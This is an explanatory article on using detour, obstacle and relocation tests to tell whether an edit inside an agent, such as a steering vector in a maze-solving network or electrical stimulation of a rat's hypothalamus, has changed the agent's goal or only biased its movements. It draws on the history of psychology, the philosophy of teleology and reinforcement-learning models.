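# Detour and obstacle tests of whether an internal edit changed an agent's goal

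## The idea of reaching one end by different means

Detour and obstacle tests are experiments on agents whose internal workings researchers have altered. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a rat in a maze or a neural network that moves a piece around a grid. Researchers can change where an agent goes without changing what it observes, by stimulating a group of neurons or overwriting a few numbers inside the network while it runs. The edit may have changed the agent's goal, or it may only have pushed the agent in a direction that happens to lead to the new destination.

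Psychologists and philosophers had a way to tell these two apart long before anyone could edit a network. If an agent is trying to reach a particular place, then moving its start, blocking its path or taking away its usual means of getting there should change what it does but not where it ends up. Equifinality is reaching the same end from different starting points or by different means.

### Romeo and the iron filings

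The best-known statement of the idea comes from the American psychologist William James, in his textbook *The Principles of Psychology* (1918, first published in 1890). In James's example, iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card for ever, though a short trip round its edge would bring them into contact with the poles. Romeo also moves towards Juliet in a straight line if nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall in the way, he climbs it or goes round.

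James's second pair is the better experiment because the air bubbles and the frog face the same obstacle. The bubbles rise through a pail of water until they meet an upside-down jar, and they stay there. A frog that needs air also swims straight up and hits the glass, but it then explores, goes back down and comes out under the rim. James described the frog's behavior as "the fixed end, the varying means", and he took the choice of means to an end as the mark of mind. In open water, however, the frog and the bubbles both go straight up, so someone who had watched them only there would have no grounds for describing them differently.

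James also reported a harder case. When acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is cut off, many frogs use the left foot instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere mechanism could not do this, because each stimulus would trigger only its own fixed response and the machine would keep moving the stump. James noted that some frogs do just that, and he did not rule on whether Pflüger and Lewes were right about the frog's mind. Still, the frog had no brain, so it takes rather little machinery to supply a second means when the first fails. Passing such a test is evidence about how behaviour is organised, but leaves open whether the agent is intelligent or conscious.

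### From embryos to a definition

The word equifinality goes back to the German embryologist Hans Driesch. In the 1890s Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a whole, if small, larva. Different beginnings led to the same end, and Driesch concluded that no physical mechanism could account for it. The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy later kept the word and dropped the mystery. Bertalanffy pointed out that open systems, which exchange matter with their surroundings, can reach the same final state from many initial ones by ordinary physics. Take a tank that gains water at a constant rate *a* and loses it at a rate *b* times the amount *x* it holds:

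d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *bx*, so *x*(*t*) = *a*/*b* + (*x*₀ − *a*/*b*)e^(−*bt*)

The starting amount *x*₀ appears only in a term that decays to zero, so the tank ends up holding *a*/*b* whether it began full or empty. Nobody would say that the tank wants to hold that amount. Since a system without a purpose can reach the same end from different starts, a useful criterion of purpose needs something more.

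In psychology, the idea is associated with Edward Tolman, who ran rats through mazes at Berkeley. Many of his fellow behaviourists wanted to break behaviour down into reflexes, each a response to a stimulus. According to Ormrod's (2008) textbook, Tolman held that this obscures the behaviour's purpose. A rat's purpose is visible in a whole run rather than a single turn, if the rat keeps going until it reaches the food and changes its turns when the maze changes.

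Philosophers turned this idea into a definition. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) defines having a goal as having a disposition that is both plastic and persistent with respect to that goal. Plasticity, a condition taken from Richard Braithwaite, means that the system is disposed to reach the goal from a wide variety of starting points. For example, a rat put into a maze by any entrance gets to the food in the middle. Persistence, taken from Ernest Nagel, means that the system corrects its course when it meets obstacles, as the rat does when it takes another passage because one has been closed.

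Tugby's *Teleology* sets out Nagel's own version, which is more formal. Nagel describes a system by the states of its parts, A, B, C and so on. Suppose the system is in some state G, and a change in one part alone would take it out of G. The system is "directively organised" towards G if the other parts then change so that it stays in G or returns to it. Nagel's stock example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys adjust how much water they remove, and the muscles how much they release, whenever drinking or sweating disturbs the balance.

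An experimenter can apply this definition without knowing how the system works, by varying the situation and observing where the system ends up. Systems can also meet the definition to different degrees, since one may compensate for a wide range of disturbances and another for only a few.

### The rats that took the long way round

In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment that shows how much the position of an obstacle matters. Their maze had three routes from the start to a food box. Route 1 ran straight there. Route 2 looped out to one side and rejoined route 1 partway along, so the two shared a final stretch. Route 3, the longest, looped out on the other side and bypassed that stretch. Hungry rats came to prefer shorter routes to longer ones. When the experimenters put a barrier near the beginning of route 1, the rats backed up to the fork and took route 2.

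For the test, Tolman and Honzik moved the barrier to the stretch shared by routes 1 and 2. A rat that ran up route 1 now met the barrier further on and came back to the fork. Most of the rats then took route 3. Out of habit they would have taken route 2, as they had whenever route 1 was closed, but route 2 now led to the same barrier.

The barrier's first position could not have shown this, because when route 1 is closed near its start, a rat with a fixed order of habits and a rat that knows how the routes connect both take route 2. They choose different routes only when the barrier is in the second position. The argument continued after this result, and in 1937 the psychologist Z. Y. Kuo published a paper on the same question titled "Forced movement or insight?"

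A later maze from Tolman's laboratory is more famous. According to an account by the radio station WVAS (2013), rats practised one path to food for four nights, after which the experimenters swapped in a new maze with many paths and blocked the familiar one. The rats typically tried the old path first and then had to pick another. Tolman and his colleagues reported that rats could take a shortcut towards the food, and they defined "the rat expects food at location L" by what a hungry rat does when its trained path is blocked and another path points straight at L. But a lamp stood near the food, so some rats may simply have run towards the light. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, knows of no psychology textbook that mentions the follow-up studies.

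An obstacle test is a trial that removes the usual route or means to the target, as with the frog under the jar, the frog without its foot and the rats at the barrier. A relocation test is a trial that changes the agent's starting position or the target's position so that different actions are needed, as when the rat was put in by another entrance. A detour is a successful route that first leads away from the target or is longer than the blocked route.

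An agent can pass an obstacle test without a detour if another route of the same length is open, and a relocation test can require a detour if the new start is behind a wall. A detour may begin by leading away from the target, and an agent that moves closer to its target at every step will never take such a route. Wolfgang Köhler, who tested chimpanzees early in the twentieth century, observed that people tend to call an animal's behaviour intelligent when circumstances block the obvious course and the animal goes round.

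### The marble in the bowl

The standard objection to the criterion is that it is too broad to be useful, because it would give a goal to nearly everything that settles into equilibrium. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it returns there if nudged. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, counts this behavior as both plastic and persistent, and the same goes for a pendulum in a gust of wind.

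Nagel answered by adding a condition. In a system with a goal, the variables that disturb it and those that restore it must be independent under the laws of nature, so that only the system's construction links them. A Watt governor, for example, uses spinning arms to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. In the marble's case, by contrast, the laws of motion fix both forces. Bedau replied that one can disconnect the marble too, by smashing the bowl. He tried several repairs to the condition and found counterexamples to each. One was a steel pendulum above a magnet, which has two independent restoring forces but no goal. He concluded that the missing ingredient is value, meaning that the behaviour has to be good for something or someone. That may be sound philosophy, but it is hard to use in a laboratory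 because nobody knows what is good for a small network in a maze.

Kodaj's reply is more useful. If the inside of the bowl has barriers, like a maze, the marble gets stuck, which shows that it was never persistent.

Bedau and Kodaj disagree about the marble largely because Bedau is thinking of pushes and Kodaj of walls. After a push, the marble can still roll back down, but a wall stops it for good if the only way past is to go uphill first. The marble therefore passes relocation tests but fails any obstacle test that requires a detour, which is a good reason not to base a claim about goals on relocation tests alone.

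Tugby considers a third response, which is to accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree. This has some appeal for experimenters, because they can report the range of starting points and obstacles for which an agent still reaches the same end, rather than having to give a yes-or-no answer.

Simple rules can also produce detours. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes *Portia* spiders, which go round obstacles to reach their prey and lose sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that the spider steers at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, although it scans the scene before setting off in a way that looks like planning. Its behaviour is still just as directed at the prey, at least where the lines lead there. But success with one kind of obstacle is weak evidence about others, because a rule that depends on a cue will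 fail when the cue no longer marks the way round.

### Seeking what is not there

Another difficulty is that an agent can seek something that does not exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed this point in 1959, and others had raised it by 1950. Okasha's example is a salmon that swims home to a stream that has dried up, and Tugby's is a team of scientists searching for an element that does not exist. Such behaviour looks as purposive as any, but no route leads to the goal, so the agent cannot show that it reaches the goal by several routes.

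This problem is worst for theories that define purpose by feedback. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, three founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in 1943 that attaining a goal requires signals from the goal at some point to direct the behaviour. A salmon gets no such signals from a stream that has dried up. It is also hard to identify the salmon's goal if it never arrives anywhere, because its movements fit many possible goals.

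One reply is that the definition concerns dispositions. The salmon would reach its stream by various routes if the stream still ran, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. This works well enough for the salmon but less well for goals that nothing could satisfy. Okasha prefers an account that doesn't rely on behaviour alone, in which a system pursues a goal when it has an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. For instance, the system may compare the goal with its present state and act to reduce the difference.

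Okasha's reply should suit people who edit agents, since they already work with the agent's internals. But they can't assume that the numbers they changed represent a target, because that is what the test is meant to establish. A more modest practical lesson is that a test of an edited agent should use a target that exists and that the agent could reach, since failing to reach an unreachable target is no evidence for or against a changed goal.

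Scheffler's second worry was about outcomes that always occur together. If a rat always touches its food with its snout before eating, then any behavior that leads to one also leads to the other, and the criterion can't identify which is the goal. Kodaj answers that if the two really are distinct, an experimenter can arrange a case in which one occurs without the other. The same problem often arises with edited agents. An agent that now heads for a red door in the north wall might be seeking red things, doors or the north, and an experimenter has to separate these features, for example by moving the door, to find out which.

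### How to edit an agent while it runs

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In the artificial agents considered here, the policy is usually a trained neural network that takes in a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each possible move. The network computes these probabilities through layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The unit's output for a given input is called its activation. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, while the activations change with every new observation.

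An internal edit changes an agent's activations, weights or neural activity while what the agent observes stays the same. For example, the picture of a maze that the agent sees still shows the food in the same place. If the agent now goes elsewhere, and chance doesn't explain the change, the edit caused it.

The simplest method is to add something. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers, one for each unit at some point in the network. If *h* is the list of activations there and *v* the steering vector, the edited network carries on with

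*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength. Researchers often obtain *v* by running the network on two sets of inputs that differ in one respect and subtracting the average activations for one set from those for the other. They can then add the same *v* at every step, whatever the agent is observing. It does not follow that the effect on behaviour is the same at every step, because later layers combine *v* with everything else in *h*.

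Clamping replaces activations instead of adding to them. The experimenter holds chosen units at a fixed value *c* throughout the run, so *h*ᵢ = *c* whatever the network would have computed for unit *i*. If that unit normally tracks where something is, the rest of the network receives the same value from it even when the location changes.

Patching takes its replacement values from the network itself. The experimenter records activations in one run, say with the target on the left, and writes them over the corresponding activations in another run, with the target on the right. If the agent in the second run goes left, the patched activations carried something that affected its direction. Patching has an advantage over the other two methods because the network itself produces each patched value, whereas a large *α* or an arbitrary *c* can push the network into states that never occurred in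 training. Patched values can still be inconsistent with the other activations in the second run.

In animals, experimenters stimulate or silence neurons with electrodes, drugs or light. The logic is the same, but the control is much coarser and the rest of the brain keeps reacting.

### What the original route leaves open

Suppose an agent walks west from the middle of an open room, but after an edit it walks to the east wall, where the edited target lies. The edited target is the place, object or direction that the edit is meant to make the agent pursue. One explanation is that the agent now has a new goal and picks whatever action brings that goal closer. The other is that the edit produced a redirected reflex, a changed response to a situation that the agent doesn't adjust according to whether it brings the target closer. In that case, the edit made the agent more likely to step east,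 and it kept stepping east until it reached the wall.

Both accounts predict the same walk. Along its route the agent meets a series of observations *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, and the trial shows only what the edited policy does at those *n* observations. The accounts differ over what the agent would do elsewhere, such as beyond the target, behind a wall or in front of a closed door. Repeating the trial a thousand times only makes the same *n* responses more certain. An agent could therefore reach the target every time on the original route and still have no tendency to reach it from anywhere else.

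Animal psychologists face the same problem when they study habit. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food or because it has got used to pressing, and its behavior in training is the same either way. Okasha describes how the psychologist Anthony Dickinson tells the two apart. The experimenter makes the food unattractive to the rat, then gives it the lever again. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is habit. Dickinson changes the value of the end, while Tolman and Honzik changed the route to it, but both tests require conditions that differ from training.

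For the agent in the room, the equivalent is a trial in which stepping east is the wrong move. In one such trial, the agent starts east of the target, with open floor further east. An agent that seeks the target goes west, while one with an eastward push walks away from it. In another, a wall crosses the room with a gap behind the agent, so the only route to the target begins with steps west. Different kinds of agent will handle the wall differently, but one that has gained only an eastward push will stay against it, like the filings against the card.

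## A worked example: five agents and a blocked corridor

A maze small enough to work out by hand shows how a push, a goal and some things in between differ. Each mark on this map is a square of floor, and an agent moves one square at a time.

```
      . . . .
      .     .
A . . S . x B . E .
```

The agent starts at S. The old target is a piece of food on square A, three steps to the west. The edited target is square B, three steps east through a corridor or seven steps by a loop to the north. Square x in the corridor is ordinary floor in the open layout and is filled by a visible barrier in the blocked layout. E is a second starting point, two steps east of B. A trial ends when the agent reaches B.

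Suppose the agent assigns each outcome a numerical reward, and each step on the way multiplies that reward by 0.9. The edit makes B worth 10 and the food worth 0. The corridor is then worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 and the loop 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.78, so an agent that compares them takes the corridor. With a barrier at x, only the loop is left, and its value of 4.78 still makes it worth taking.

### Five ways to walk east

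These five agents all go to B when the corridor is open, because of five different edits or mechanisms:

- In the eastward-biased agent, the edit adds a large constant to the score for stepping east, whatever the layout.
- The straight-line agent stores a target's coordinates and takes the open step that brings it closest to them as the crow flies. If no step brings it closer, it stays put. The edit replaces A's coordinates with B's.
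- The successor agent stores how often it can expect to visit each square after each possible first step, and multiplies those figures by the rewards. The edit changes the rewards.
- The planner has a map of which step leads where, corrects it when it sees a barrier, and works out the best route before each move. Again the edit changes the rewards.
- The misinformed planner works in the same way but still gives the food 10 and B nothing. The edit changes its record of where the food is, from A to B.

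| Agent | Open corridor, from S | Blocked corridor, from S | Open corridor, from E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastward-biased | Reaches B in 3 steps | Stops at the barrier | Walks away from B to the east wall |
| Straight-line | Reaches B in 3 steps | Stops at the barrier | Reaches B in 2 steps |
| Successor | Reaches B in 3 steps | Stops at the barrier | Reaches B in 2 steps |
| Planner | Reaches B in 3 steps | Reaches B in 7 steps | Reaches B in 2 steps |
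| Misinformed planner | Reaches B in 3 steps | Reaches B in 7 steps | Reaches B in 2 steps |

Moving the start to E exposes only the eastward bias. The straight-line agent turns round and walks to B. In the blocked corridor it gets stuck at S, because a step north would increase its distance to B from 3 squares to √10 ≈ 3.16. If an experimenter places it at the north-west corner of the loop, however, every further step along the loop brings it closer, and it reaches B. It would therefore pass an obstacle test that started there.

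The planner compares whole routes. With the barrier in place, the route that starts north is worth 4.78. The route that starts east enters a dead end and has to double back, so it takes nine steps in total and is worth 3.87. The planner therefore takes its first step north.

The two planners behave identically in all three columns because B has the same role in both calculations. People can dispute whether an edit like the misinformed planner's gives an agent a new goal or only a false belief, and trials of this kind can't settle it.

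### A value that goes out of date

The successor agent has the right rewards and knows a good deal about the maze, yet it walks into the barrier. Its table is a *successor representation*, an idea that the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in the 1990s. For a given policy, the entry for squares *s* and *s*′ is the number of visits to *s*′ that the agent can expect after starting at *s*, with later visits counting for less:

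*M*(*s*, *s*′) = E[ Σₜ *γ*ᵗ · 1(*s*ₜ = *s*′) | *s*₀ = *s* ]

E is the average over possible runs, *γ* is the discount of 0.9, and the term 1(*s*ₜ = *s*′) is 1 if the agent is at *s*′ after *t* steps and 0 otherwise. To get the value of a square, the agent multiplies each expected count by the reward *R* on that square and adds up the results:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′)

The agent in the maze keeps a separate row for each first step. Suppose it filled in the table before the edit, on exploratory runs where it turned round only at dead ends and stopped on reaching A or B. Runs that began east from S always reached B on the third step, so the entry for B in the east row is 0.9³ = 0.729. In the north row it is 0.9⁷ = 0.478. When the edit sets B's reward to 10, multiplying each entry by the reward gives 7.29 for east and 4.78 for north, so the agent heads for B although it has never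 had a reward there.

A barrier at x does not change the table. The entry for the corridor is still 0.729 and the product is still 7.29, which is the value of a route that is now blocked.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated both situations. They first let an agent of this type explore a grid maze at random, then repeatedly placed it on a newly rewarded square. On its first test run, it found the shortest route from the starting square. For the detour, they trained the agent to reach a reward, blocked the route, and placed the agent beside the barrier until it learned that it could not get through. This corrected the row for that square but left the rows for the squares leading to it unchanged. When returned to the starting square, the agent headed for the barrier again, whereas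 a full planner took the detour. Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that let the successor agent pass the detour test.

The successor agent fails only with new obstacles. If the barrier had been at x while this agent was exploring, the corridor's 0.729 would never have entered its table, the loop would have had the highest value, and the agent would have taken the loop after the edit. The straight-line agent would still have stopped at the barrier. A detour around an old obstacle therefore distinguishes the successor agent from the straight-line agent, but distinguishing the successor agent from the planner requires an obstacle that appeared after learning.

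The table also depends on what the agent did while learning. If the agent had only walked from S to the food, the table's entries for B would be zero, and multiplying them by ten would still give zero. An edit could then change the agent's rewards as intended without making it move towards B, even in the open layout.

### Swapped rewards and swapped routes

Researchers have used the same contrast to find out how people plan. In one experiment, 58 people learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence again. In some games the researchers had swapped the two rewards, and in others they had swapped which third picture followed each second picture. Either change reversed which opening picture led to the larger reward. The participants then had to say which opening picture they preferred.

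A planner would handle both changes equally well, while a pure successor agent would adjust to the swapped rewards but not to the swapped links. People adjusted to both, but more to the rewards, and they took longer to answer after a change in the links. A mixture of the two mechanisms fitted the results better than either alone.

A second experiment, with choices in the rooms of a castle, addressed the possibility that people simply learn about rewards more easily than about links. In one version only the rewards changed, but this made a different choice best in a middle room, where a stored table would still reflect the old choice. People did about as badly in this version as when the links changed, and worse than when a change of rewards left the best choices in the middle rooms the same.

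Mazes with real detours give similar results. De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, built a square arena from a 10 × 10 grid of removable floor units, with a hidden goal. Nine rats navigated the physical arena for chocolate milk, and 18 people navigated a virtual copy for money. After training on the complete floor, both species navigated the same 25 layouts in which missing units blocked the direct route, with ten trials per layout and 45 seconds per trial. The researchers compared their paths with those of three simulated learners: a planner, a successor agent, and a habit learner that stores only the value of each move.

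The successor agent was the best fit for 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. People behaved more like the planner in the first five trials on a new layout and more like the successor agent in the last five, when the routes were also longer. The successor agent matched more of the humans' paths, but the planner's success rate was closest to theirs, so comparing success rates alone would have pointed to the wrong mechanism.

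The simulated agents in this study also kept learning. The successor agent began to avoid dead ends after a few trials on a layout, so by the fifth trial it could be mistaken for an agent that plans detours. The planner made poor choices on each new layout until it had explored it. If an edited agent can learn during the test, its first attempt at a new barrier is the informative one. The agent must also be able to perceive the barrier, since a planner with an outdated map walks into walls too.

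### A score for blocked layouts

Real agents seldom pass or fail on every trial. An edited network might reach B in 60% of blocked layouts, and that figure is hard to read by itself. Perhaps the unedited network often passes through B on its way elsewhere, or perhaps it can't manage this kind of detour even for something it was trained to seek. Two comparison rates deal with this:

score = (edited rate − unedited rate) / (real-goal rate − unedited rate)

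The unedited rate is how often the agent reaches B without the edit. The real-goal rate is how often the unedited agent reaches B when the object it seeks is there. If the edited rate is 0.60, the unedited rate is 0.10 and the real-goal rate is 0.90, the score is (0.60 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.625. The edit has then produced five-eighths of the increase in reaching B that a real goal there would produce.

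With a real-goal rate of 0.62, the same edited agent would score 0.96. It would still fail on many layouts, but nearly all of those failures would come from its difficulty getting round walls. If the agent hardly ever reaches even its real goal, the denominator is close to zero and the layouts are too hard to test the edit. If each rate comes from 100 separate layouts, sampling error makes a score of 0.625 uncertain by about 0.13 either way.

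It also helps to compute the score for open layouts. An eastward bias would score well there whenever the target lay to the east, but its score would drop towards zero once barriers blocked the direct route. The score measures how well the edit substitutes for a real goal on these layouts, but it doesn't identify the mechanism, since two agents with equal scores may work differently.

All three rates need a limit on the number of steps. In a finite maze where every square is reachable from every other, an agent that picks its moves at random will eventually reach B with probability 1, so without a limit it would pass every time. In the blocked maze above, an agent that chooses evenly among the open moves takes 105 steps on average to get from S to B. Subtracting the unedited agent's rate doesn't correct for random movement, because the unedited agent goes purposefully to A and the edit itself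 may have caused the random movement.

A limit of nine steps is about right here. An agent that tries the corridor, meets the barrier, turns back and takes the loop needs exactly nine, whereas the random wanderer arrives within nine steps in only about 1.5% of trials. De Cothi and colleagues used a 45-second limit for the same purpose, and limited their simulated agents to 45 moves. The limit should depend on the shortest open route, because a fixed number that is strict in a large maze may give a random wanderer enough time to succeed in a small one.

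### Agents as systems that would adapt

A barrier changes what an agent's actions do, because a step east that used to lead along the corridor now leads nowhere. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose defining an agent by its response to such changes, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They contrast this with a rock that happens to fit a pipe and stops the water as well as any plug, but would be the same shape if the pipe were wider. Similarly, the eastward-biased agent's policy suits the open corridor, but the agent would still try to go east if the corridor were blocked.

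Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, and ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice sent the mouse the wrong way three-quarters of the time, the two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should choose left. Moving the cheese instead would have the same effect.

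But the mouse has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy, which it can take into account, from changes made afterwards. If an experimenter alters the ice for a single run without warning, the mouse will still choose to go right, and this is not evidence against its being an agent. The barrier at x has to be visible for the same reason.

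The definition can also be used to test whether an agent wants something for itself or for what it leads to. Suppose an experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that wanted the cheese would stop adjusting to the ice, while one that wanted to stand on the right-hand square would keep adjusting. However, the method can compare only the variables the experimenter included in the model. If the cheese is missing from the model, the mouse's position will look like its goal, just as square B might look like the goal of an agent that is after something usually found there.

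The definition, applied strictly, excludes some likely candidates. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent by this definition, though the thermostat together with its designers would be. Kenton and colleagues say much the same of a trained policy, which generally won't adapt once its weights are fixed. They attribute the agency to the training process.

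Whether that verdict rules out most edited networks before any test begins depends on what counts as the policy. A network that takes a picture of the maze as input applies one fixed rule from pictures to moves, and a barrier doesn't change that rule. But the network's choices within a single layout can be treated as a policy for that layout, with the picture providing the information about what each step will do. On this reading, an obstacle test is a small version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, limited to changes that are visible in the picture. Swapping the controls, so that "east" moves the agent west, would be a harsher version, because a network with fixed weights and no memory of its earlier moves couldn't detect the swap.

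### What success at many goals implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach, assuming that an agent is competent and asking what it must have learned. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one square, then another, then taking a certain step there, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent can handle sequences of up to *n* sub-goals. A failure rate of *δ* means that it achieves each goal with at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible probability.

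The theorem concerns *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If the agent meets the standard for all goals up to length *n*, its policy alone fixes an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

Suppose a slippery step works with probability 0.8 and an agent has *δ* = 0.1. If the agent can handle only two sub-goals, the bound is 0.60, which is almost uninformative. If it can handle 50, the bound is 0.085. In the maze above, every move either works or doesn't, so *P* is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero.

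The proof gives a method for inferring these probabilities from the agent's choices. The tester gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press the left button and then have at most *k* of 100 attempts at the slippery step succeed, or press the right button and then have more than *k* succeed. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. It presses right when *k* is small and left when *k* is large, and it switches near *k* = 80, which puts *P* at about 0.8. The method needs no access to the agent's internals. Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with low average error as long as the agents' average failure rate was low, even though they failed completely at some goals.

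The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the best policy for such goals is compatible with any value of *P*, so the policy contains no information about *P*. The original theorem also assumes an agent that observes its whole environment and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires competence at far fewer goals. For agents that randomise, as most neural policies do, the failure rate must be below one half.

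These theorems don't apply to an edited agent just because it found its way to B. They concern many goals in one fixed environment, whereas a detour test usually has one goal and many layouts. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier result about agents that adapt to changed environments, and conclude that adapting requires strictly more knowledge, including causal knowledge. The earlier result also requires success across a large set of changes, and a handful of blocked mazes is too few. An edit that could send an agent to any of many targets, in any order, would come closer to meeting the conditions of the 2025 theorem.

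Even then, the theorem shows only that a policy contains a model of the world, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The successor agent illustrates the difference. Russek and colleagues point out that its table is *M* = (I − *γT*)⁻¹, where *T* is the matrix of single-step moves under the agent's policy and I is the identity matrix. Anyone who has the table can work backwards to *T* = (I − *M*⁻¹)/*γ*, delete the blocked square and find the loop. The successor agent never does this calculation, so it walks into the barrier even though its table contains the information needed to find the way round.

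## Rats stimulated to eat and drink

In the 1960s researchers were already arguing about whether an internal edit had changed a rat's goal. When a thin electrode passes a weak current into the lateral hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, a rat that has eaten its fill may start eating again within seconds. It usually stops when the current stops. The current is a crude internal edit. It may make the rat hungry, or it may only trigger the movements of eating, which get food into the stomach because food happens to be in front of the rat.

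Early observers had some reason to suspect that stimulation produced only movements. In 1943 Brügger reported that stimulated cats ate inedible things as well as food. Chisholm (1971), in *Electrically elicited behavior in the rat*, mentions a 1956 proposal that the stimulated animals were just chewing indiscriminately.

### A bar that delivers food

The two explanations predict different behavior when the food is somewhere else. The psychologist Neal Miller stimulated rats that were full but slightly thirsty while they drank from a tube. The rats left the water and did what they had previously learned to do to get food. An urge to chew or swallow whatever was nearby would have kept them at the tube. Miller also trained hungry rats to press a bar for food and then fed them until they were full. When he stimulated them, they pressed the bar again.

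These rats already knew how to get food, so the current might have revived old habits of pressing and chewing. Coons, Levak and Miller (1965), in *Lateral Hypothalamus*, addressed this objection by having rats learn to press a bar for food while the current was on. The rats pressed only the bar that delivered food, whether it did so every time or only sometimes. Restlessness caused by the current would not explain that preference. According to Chisholm, the rats also chose the correct bar later, after 48 hours without food, so they could use what they had learned under stimulation when they were actually hungry. Mendelson and Chorover found in the same year that stimulation could motivate rats to learn a new maze route to food.

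This is good evidence against a motor habit. A fixed sequence of eating movements does not include pressing a bar the rat has never used, and the rats pressed it because it brought food. But a rat would learn to press the bar for food whether it was hungry or the current had made the act of eating attractive.

Chisholm found some support for the second possibility. In one experiment, rats could press a bar to give themselves three seconds of current. They pressed more when they also had the object they used under stimulation, which was food, water or wood, depending on the rat. The rats that gnawed wood also pressed more, though no one thinks they had a bodily need for it.

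### Taking the food away

Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1968), in *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus*, challenged the hunger explanation by changing what was in the cage. They gave each rat food, water and wooden wedges, and raised the current until the rat reliably ate, drank or gnawed. They then removed the object the rat had chosen and kept the current the same. Each night, the rat received 30 seconds of stimulation every five minutes for twelve hours, a total of 144 bursts.

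After a few nights, the rats began to use one of the remaining objects, so a rat that had been eating might start to drink or gnaw. Chisholm reports that Valenstein's group could always produce such a switch, although it took longer in rats with long experience of the first object. The new behaviour was as consistent as the old one. When the researchers put all three objects back, a rat was about as likely to show the new behaviour as the old.

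A rat in a cage without food can't reach food by any means, so this isn't a failed obstacle test. What the rat did instead is informative, because hunger is no reason to gnaw wood, and a rat that was only hungry should have gone back to eating once it had food again.

Valenstein and colleagues concluded that learning helps link the stimulation to a particular behaviour. But the rats can't simply be learning to associate the current with whatever they are doing at the time. In a later experiment, Valenstein and Cox stimulated food-deprived rats, which ate during and between bursts of current. Yet these rats were as likely to become stimulated drinkers as stimulated eaters. Chisholm likewise found that pairing the current with drinking did not determine which behaviour the current later produced.

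Replacing one food with another tests hunger more directly, because a hungry rat can still get what it needs. *Hypothalamic control of interoceptive hunger* (Siemian, Arenivar and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that if researchers take away the food a rat has been eating under stimulation and offer a different one, the rat does not switch to it. The rats fail this obstacle test, even though they could learn a new way to get a familiar food. If the current gave them a goal, that goal was narrower than getting something to eat.

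In *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation* (1970), Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski wrote that the states that accompany stimulated eating and drinking differ significantly from natural hunger and thirst. They also argued that the hypothalamus is much less neatly divided by function than most researchers assumed.

### Several circuits under one electrode

In *Organization of Eating and Drinking Sites in the Lateral Hypothalamus* (Wise, 1969), Roy Wise proposed a simpler explanation for the switching, that the current activates separate eating and drinking circuits at the same time. An electrode is crude enough to do this. *Introducing the PLOS ONE Collection on the neuroscience of reward* points out that current also affects nerve fibres passing through the area, so it is hard to know how much of the behaviour comes from the neurons at the electrode's tip.

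Wise thought that Valenstein's procedure had hidden the second circuit. Valenstein's group tested the rats with all three objects present and stopped raising the current as soon as one behaviour appeared. If drinking needed less current than eating, the rat would drink, and nobody would find out that a stronger current could also make it eat. Wise therefore tested each behaviour with only the relevant object in the box, and adjusted the current in small steps to find the lowest level that produced it.

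Stimulation through 24 of 36 electrodes in 18 rats produced eating, drinking or gnawing. Before any overnight stimulation, 23 of those 24 electrodes produced at least two of these behaviours, and 15 produced all three. At one electrode, drinking required 14 microamps and eating required 28, so a test fixed at 20 microamps would have shown only drinking.

Wise also offered an explanation for why a second behaviour appeared only after several nights. In eight rats tested daily for ten days, the current needed for eating and drinking fell, in one case by 47 microamps. By the end, both behaviours needed less current than either had needed at the start. A fixed current that was at first enough only for eating could therefore become enough for drinking too, without any change in what the circuits did. Wise suggested that the rats might have stopped freezing or exploring when the current came on,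 or learned where the water spout was.

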